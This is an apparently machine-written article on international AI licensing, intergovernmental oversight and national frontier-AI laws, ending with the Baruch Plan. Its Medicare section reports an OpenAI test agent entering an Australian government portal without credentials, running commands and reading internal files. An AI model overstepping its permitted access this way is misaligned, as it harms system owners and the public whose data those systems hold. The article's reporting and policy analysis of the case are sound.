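# International coordination on AI safety: harmonised licensing and intergovernmental oversight

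## What a licence for AI is, and why it stops at the border

International coordination on AI safety is the attempt by governments to make their rules for frontier AI work together across borders. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Most of its developers are in the United States and China, while people in almost every country use it. Two ideas recur in proposals for coordination. Under harmonised licensing, countries would require permission before a company builds or sells a frontier system, and would make their requirements similar enough that one country could give some weight to permission granted by another. Under intergovernmental oversight, a body set up by several states would study the systems, write standards for them or inspect their developers. Governments already use versions of both for aircraft, medicines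 and nuclear material, but for frontier AI both are still mostly proposals.

### Permission and its alternatives

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, and lets the authority withdraw that permission. The applicant has to show that the activity is safe enough, and the authority has to know enough to judge.

Other kinds of rule demand less of the company and the authority than a licence does. Under registration, a company files its name and the details of its system and may then go ahead. The authority keeps a list but cannot refuse. Disclosure duties require a company to publish or report certain facts, such as test results or accidents, but the company still decides whether to proceed. Under liability rules, a company acts as it likes and pays damages or faces prosecution if harm follows. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the company can drop.

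OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, run programmes that closely resemble licensing. The companies open their models' stronger hacking abilities only to users whose identity they have checked, and they can cut a user off. But each company writes its own criteria and no public authority backs them, a weakness that Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out.

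The main argument for requiring permission in advance is that liability and incident reports come too late. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues, in a November 2026 paper summarised by Biometric Update, that the release of a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to everyone before any offence or reportable incident has occurred. The argument is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone can then copy and run them and nobody can recall them. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off.

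Fusco stops short of proposing a licence. He prefers confidential notification to a regulator, with a risk assessment and restricted access where a model has serious hacking capability and exposure is foreseeable. Broad requirements before release would burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research. Licensing also requires staff who can evaluate frontier models. Without them, an authority will either approve applications without proper scrutiny or leave them undecided, and its licences will give little assurance to anyone, least of all a foreign government deciding whether to rely on them.

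### What the permission could cover

A licensing law has to specify what it licenses, and that determines who applies. If it licenses developers, the company holds the licence, much as an airline holds an operating certificate, and the authority examines the company's security, staff and testing methods. If it licenses training runs, the developer still applies, but it needs permission for each run that would use more than a set amount of computation. This compute threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the authority must base its decision on the developer's plan.

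A release licence lets the authority test the finished model. The holder is whoever puts the model on the market, usually the developer, though a firm that substantially alters another company's model might need its own licence. This is the type of licence most like a medicine's approval. It does not cover what the developer does with the model in-house before release.

Governments could also license data centres. The operator would hold the licence, and its conditions could include identifying customers and reporting very large training runs, so the rule would also cover a foreign developer that rents the machines. The last option is to license the export of chips, model weights or remote access to a model. The seller holds this licence, and the exporting state decides who abroad gets what.

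Remote access can be awkward to control. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and, according to Biometric Update, disabled both models for all users for 18 days. Although the directive was a ban, an export licence for remote access would depend on the same missing identity checks.

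### The Medicare portal

That same month an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own by operating software. OpenAI was testing this one internally, without the safeguards it normally builds into public models, and the task was to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list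 of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI could have stopped the intrusion, since it controlled the agent and its internet access. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might also have stopped it. The portal was a dated system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the government's own monitoring missed the intrusion. There was no regulator between the two. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. It did have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The Office of AI, which is to oversee the design of national standards, did not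 exist until July.

An Australian release licence would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not released the model. Only a licence for the developer or for the testing would have applied. The US government was best placed to require one, since OpenAI is based there, but the federal process for such models is voluntary.

Australia learned of the breach twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past tests that followed a July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff found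 it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard a week later. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the two sides also had no agreed address for such a message and no agreed name for what had happened. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade report, notes that companies can choose whether to disclose such incidents, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report.

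The government commissioned a rapid review and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not the report. The only public finding about the breach is that the agent reached no sensitive personal data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report shows that Australia's cyber defences are "really good". Outsiders cannot check that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the agency learning of the intrusion from the agent's developer. The recommendations are cautiously worded. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and should also consider a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

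Ministers also plan a regulator that can issue fines, and standards for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The legislation is due in 2027. Australia is therefore preparing disclosure duties, a form of criminal liability and a market-access condition, meaning a standard that a company must meet to sell in the country. Ministers have not announced any requirement for companies to get permission in advance.

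The plan's reach depends on how much a company stands to lose in Australia. OpenAI has customers there and sent its chief strategy officer to Sydney to apologise. If a developer with no Australian business ran the same test and caused the same breach, the Australian government could rely only on criminal law and diplomacy. Criminal law did little in OpenAI's case. Computer intrusion is an offence in Australia, but according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation.

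A state can try to apply its rules beyond its borders. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new international bodies, lists this as one of five routes to international governance. The state regulates at home and relies on export controls or the pull of a large market to change conduct elsewhere. Lawyers call the market version the Brussels Effect, after the European Union, whose standards foreign firms often adopt everywhere. It is less promising for a smaller market such as Australia. Australia also wants AI companies to train models on its soil, partly because it expects that to give its authorities more influence over them, but a government trying to attract an industry has a reason to regulate it leniently. This is an example of jurisdictional competition, in which countries adjust their rules to attract or keep an industry. Such competition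 can lower standards or, where a large market sets the terms, raise them.

### Four degrees of harmonisation

The alternative is for states to bring their rules closer together, which they can do to very different extents.

The mildest degree of harmonisation is shared definitions and incident classes. States agree on what counts as a frontier model, a serious incident or a near miss, and on when the reporting deadline starts to run. Each still decides what to require and whom to punish. A government gives up little except its own definitions, although reports in a common format also make it easier for others to see how often its companies have accidents. OpenAI would not have had to send its message to a public inbox if states had shared a class for "agent entered a foreign government's system" and each country had named a recipient.

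Common tests and a common application file go further. Every authority accepts the same evaluations and evidence but reaches its own verdict, so two countries can disagree about identical results. Each state gives up the choice of what to measure. This can be a bigger loss than it sounds, because tests for hacking or weapons knowledge may draw on secrets that intelligence agencies do not share, and a country that cares about a risk the others ignore has to persuade them to include it or pay to test for it separately.

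Under mutual recognition of licences, if country A licenses a model, country B treats that licence as its own instead of making a separate decision. B can usually suspend or leave the arrangement, but until it does, its citizens depend on A's inspectors, and companies have a motive to apply wherever inspectors are most lenient. Mutual recognition therefore works only between authorities that trust each other and can audit each other's work.

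AI complicates the recognition of foreign licences in two ways. First, the home state of a leading developer may not issue licences at all. Second, most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so recognition would be largely one-way. Australia, for example, would accept American or Chinese decisions far more often than either country would accept Australian ones. Biometric Update lists the recognition of foreign evaluations among the questions that a UN convention on AI would still have to settle.

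In the most centralised arrangement, an international body issues one licence that is valid in every member state. Members give up the power to license AI themselves and, unless they keep a right to refuse, the power to forbid what the body has licensed. They also have to admit the body's inspectors to companies and data centres that they may regard as strategic assets. The International Seabed Authority does something similar when it grants contracts for mineral exploration in the deep seabed. But that seabed lies outside every country's jurisdiction, so no government had to hand over control of territory or firms it already regulated, as the United States and China would have to do with AI.

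Two countries can harmonise some parts of licensing more than others. They might use the same incident classes and tests for hacking ability, but decide separately whether a model can be released.

### What intergovernmental bodies can do

Issuing licences is only one task that states might give to a common body, and not the one most often proposed. Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals for AI into seven models by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible bodies, which overlap with those models. The Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and the AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing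 power for safety work.

| Function in Maas and Villalobos | Existing body with that function | Nearest body in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
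| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency, through its inspections | Advanced AI Governance Organisation, if it monitors compliance |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | World Health Organization | None |
| International joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

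Harmonised licensing relies mainly on coordination and enforcement. A coordinating body can write the shared definitions and tests while national authorities still make the licensing decisions. Mutual recognition needs somebody to check the national authorities. A single international licence needs a body that can refuse a company and enforce the refusal, a power most international organisations lack.

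Critics in Maas and Villalobos's review doubt that scientific consensus-building, which looks the easiest of the seven to copy, would transfer well to AI. The IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, and climate scientists work with open data, whereas companies hold much of the evidence about AI. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI. Maas and Villalobos also caution, about proposals for new institutions of every kind, that states have recently tended to extend existing institutions rather than found new ones, and that the United States in particular has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

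## The national rules that exist now: the EU, the United States, China and South Korea

The European Union, China, South Korea and a few American states already have AI rules, while Australia is still writing its own. A developer that sells worldwide must comply with all the existing rules at once. A hypothetical California company shows how they compare. It has annual revenue of more than $500 million, trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and offers it to the public in the EU, the United States, China and South Korea.

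### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, meaning that its failure or misuse could do harm across the whole EU market. The company's training run passes that threshold when it is one-twentieth complete.

The company must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will. A company that has planned its training run knows well in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. By the time the model goes on sale, the company also needs a legal representative in the EU, technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Because of the systemic risk, it must test the model (including with simulated attacks),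 reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds detail to the Act's requirements. A company that signs it writes a safety and security framework and gives the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, a report on each model by the time of launch. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

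Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

The Act does require something closer to advance approval for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) notes that Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before such a system goes on the market. But providers carry out most of these assessments themselves, and the requirement does not apply to a general-purpose model as such.

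### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the company's model also exceeds. Most of the law's duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

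When the company launches a model, it publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models in-house.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident. Two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On the facts made public, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal was none of these, so the frontier AI law in force in OpenAI's home state at the time probably did not oblige the company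 to tell anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer could not wait until it had finished validating the facts, as OpenAI said it had done when it explained its delay to Australia.

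New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement about their owners and addresses before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Wiley Rein describes a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file but no power to reject a filing, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing.

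Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds the first American requirement for an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of its report. The developer pays, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework, but not whether the model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience.

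California has also considered certification. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could still have sold models without certification.

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to find out whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this from classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model. Under the text in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), this part of the order cannot be read as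 authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers can decline, the criteria may be too narrow and 30 days may be too short. The process is also largely secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the framework. Even so, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray think that companies could come to feel they must follow the arrangements. That may happen inside the United States, but a foreign regulator could hardly rely on tests without knowing what they contain or how a model performed.

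In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or test method, so two companies could both keep their promises and produce results that nobody can compare.

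### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, and China sets no compute threshold for these services. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which normally includes any public chatbot, needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Although it is called a filing, in practice officials test the service before launch, and the company cannot lawfully open it to the public until they accept the filing.

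The tests are mainly about content. Under February 2024 guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. The guidance's list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". According to Völkerrechtsblog, enforcement depends heavily on how officials interpret the rules, which may spare companies lawsuits but exposes them to selective enforcement. The California company would have a further difficulty, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. If it served Chinese users from abroad without complying, the CAC could have the service blocked.

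South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet criteria for how advanced and how risky they are. A company with such a system would have to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to label generated content. Foreign companies that meet any of several size tests, such as annual revenue of a trillion won (roughly $700 million), must have a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Völkerrechtsblog criticises the Act for leaving much of its content to later decrees and guidelines.

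| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Deadline | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Could one document serve several regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, test, reduce systemic risk | Notice in 2 weeks; incidents in 2–15 days under the Code | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal | Yes, framework and model report |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Framework and transparency report | Report by launch; incidents in 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million | Yes, same two documents |
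| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As California | As California, plus disclosure statement | Statement before operating; incidents in 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, except the statement |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As California | As California, plus disclosure statement and yearly audit | Framework and audit from 2028; incidents in 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, except the statement and audit |
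| Executive Order 14409 | NSA finding on hacking ability | None; access by invitation | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | NSA and other agencies | None | No, the process is confidential |
| White House Accord | Company signs | Internal controls, outside evaluator, board committee | None set | None | None | Perhaps the outside evaluation |
| China's Interim Measures | Public service that can shape opinion | Security assessment and filing | Before launch | CAC | Suspension; fines under other laws | No, the tests are about content |
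| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Manage risk and report to ministry | No fixed day | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | Partly, the risk assessment |

Only China requires a licence in the strict sense, and that licence is for offering a service to the public. None of the four jurisdictions requires permission to train a frontier model. The EU can take a dangerous model off the market. The American states can fine a company for breaking its own published promises, but the fines are small for a large company. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would still be $1 million.

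### Writing one document for several regulators

The company can reuse much of its paperwork. California and New York both accept the required information in a system card, the long technical report that developers already publish with a new model. The EU's framework and model report contain much of the same information. A sensible company would write one full version for the AI Office and publish a redacted one for the American states, which allow redactions for trade secrets and security. Korea's ministry could accept parts of the same risk assessment, but the company would have to prepare the Chinese file separately.

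SB 53 also allows limited recognition of another government's rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. California then treats a developer as compliant if it declares that it will follow the federal standard. A developer that then fails to meet that standard violates California law, so even non-binding federal guidance would bind a company that chose this route. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. All three states' provisions cover only federal standards, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count.

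Völkerrechtsblog suggests extending the idea across borders, as the EU does when it decides that a foreign country protects personal data adequately. For AI safety, the obstacle is partly constitutional, because American states cannot make treaties. California therefore could not sign one with the EU to recognise each other's decisions. The federal government could, but it has no binding frontier AI rules to offer in return.

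### Why a state might choose lax rules

Suppose two states, A and B, host AI companies, and each has to choose strict or lax rules. The payoffs combine safety, investment and jobs, all of which a state values. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax, because companies move to A or grow faster there. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax but only 1 by being strict, because it then loses the industry and still suffers harm from B's models. So A does better with lax rules whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise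 whether or not the other keeps it.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* applies this reasoning to AI. A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome moves to another, and avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage.

The game assumes, however, that a strict state cannot influence companies in a lax one. It can do so by making market access conditional on meeting its standard. Suppose the strict state keeps out products that fail the standard, and this lowers the lax state's payoff by p. A lax state with a strict neighbour then gets 4 − p, which is less than the 3 it would get by being strict if p is greater than 1. In that case, two strict states have no reason to loosen their rules. If both states are lax, neither has a reason to become strict first, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1 unless its market power also made up that loss,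 as a large market's might.

### The evidence for a race to the bottom

The clearest support for the game's prediction comes from the United States, where the stated reason for weakening a rule was fear of losing to a rival. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 would have required a 90-day review before release. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, Trump rejected it on 21 May 2026 over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The order he signed two weeks later asks for an optional 30-day review.

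Britain is a less clear example of the same pattern. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) urged the UK to legislate early and set a model for other countries, a "London Effect". It proposed that the law rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep direct powers for emergencies. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. Competition may be one reason for this, but there are many other possible reasons.

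The EU's record is mixed. In July 2026 a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of those duties had been due in August 2026. The Commission wanted to help European companies compete, which fits the theory, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The same package added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, took effect on schedule.

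In the game, a strict state loses because companies leave, but the United States could also punish one directly through trade, including in industries that have nothing to do with AI. In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December the US Trade Representative named European firms, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that might face restrictions in return. It is hard to tell how far the threats influenced the Omnibus, since many European companies also wanted the delay.

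Companies have withheld products from EU markets. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the bloc's regulatory environment was unpredictable. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU months after its launch elsewhere, and in 2023 OpenAI shut ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian privacy regulator. Privacy law was the main issue in all three cases. They show that developers will leave a market for a while when a rule affects a particular product, and that the EU's size does not always prevent this.

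There is much less evidence that developers have moved their research or training to escape a safety law, and United Nations University gives no example. Threats to leave are easier to find, and they can weaken a law even if no one moves. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. A year later OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it regulated models by size rather than by how people used them.

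Moving would also achieve little, because the EU's duties depend on where a company sells, and the three American laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that covers every major frontier developer in the world. If the California company moved its headquarters to Texas or Dubai, it would still have to file the same reports.

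### How far the Brussels effect goes

Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the Brussels effect in 2012, argued that it requires a big market, a regulator able to enforce strict standards, customers who cannot move elsewhere, and companies that find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

That last condition partly holds for frontier AI. A developer will not train a second model costing hundreds of millions of dollars just for Europe, so a rule about training or securing the weights tends to affect the model everywhere. A risk framework written for the AI Office is as easy to publish in California as in Brussels. But a company can easily switch features on or off, delay a launch or change the answer filters in a single country. Rules about outputs therefore have little effect in other countries, and China's content rules apply mainly to services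 in China.

The effect has been more visible inside the United States. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its law to match California's definitions, and Illinois copied most of both laws. Each copy was stricter than the original in some respect. New York cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and raised the fine for repeat violations, and Illinois added audits. The two-state game predicts the opposite. The likely reason is that stricter rules carried little risk for these states, because a developer cannot escape them by moving to a neighbouring state and will not give up New York's customers to avoid a disclosure statement.

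### The dispute over pre-emption

The strongest pressure on state laws has come from the federal government. Under pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that state laws may give way where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws, a question no court has settled.

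Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it but before any court ruled. The new version relies on notices to users and drops many of the testing requirements. The state loosened its rules under pressure from lawsuits rather than from a rival state attracting its companies.

Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A House bill introduced a year later, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and originally barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants a "floor", meaning that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November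 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor has not signed on to the changes.

The November elections improved the prospects of a federal law, but a presidential veto could still block it. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as 80,000 Hours point out in a podcast episode on the new Congress, so up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. 80,000 Hours therefore want California to take stronger measures as a stopgap.

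Industry would prefer one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, which is that rules can conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online safety laws that require a site to verify users' ages while restricting the data it could use to do so. He also warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. The complaint is weaker for the frontier laws, because their thresholds and the main documents they require are nearly identical.

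On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the variety, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also objected to a proposal to suspend state laws for three years, which he considers a lifetime in AI. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The National Governors Association takes a similar position, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. It wants the federal government to handle national and international risks, and the states to keep control over how people use AI in areas the states already oversee.

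Experimenting with different rules makes sense where the harms are small enough to learn from and the results are public. Some of the results from US states will be public. California's first yearly summary of incident reports may come from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, and Illinois will have audit reports after that. But the same few developers are subject to all three laws. A company with one compliance team will probably report every incident within 72 hours, whatever California allows, and an Illinois audit will examine the framework that the company also uses in New York, so it will be hard to tell which state's rule had an effect. Comparing the EU with China would avoid that problem, but the two governments are testing for such different things that the results would be little help in judging which approach makes frontier models safer.

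## Nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments came closest to an international licence for a dangerous technology in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, published a plan for an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned or leased the world's uranium mines. It alone would have run the reactors that make plutonium in quantity and the plants that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Either material can fuel a bomb. Governments and companies could have done safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence from the authority.

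The advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered leaving the dangerous plants in national hands and sending inspectors. They rejected this because an enrichment plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. If the authority had a monopoly, any nationally run enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a large lead.

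Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union objected to both additions. At the time, most UN members sided with the United States, so the veto was the Soviet government's only protection against being outvoted on a punishment that might mean war. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, also proposed reversing the order, so that states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Neither side could safely go first. If the Americans disarmed before inspections began, they would be unable to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which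 it was. If inspections came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and end its project while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after disarming, the Americans would still know how to build more.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to cement American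 dominance, and warn that a rival will see an AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

### What governments built instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute entered into force in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It does not run mines or enrichment plants or license anyone. Its Board of Governors, now made up of 35 states, takes the agency's main decisions by vote, and no member has a veto.

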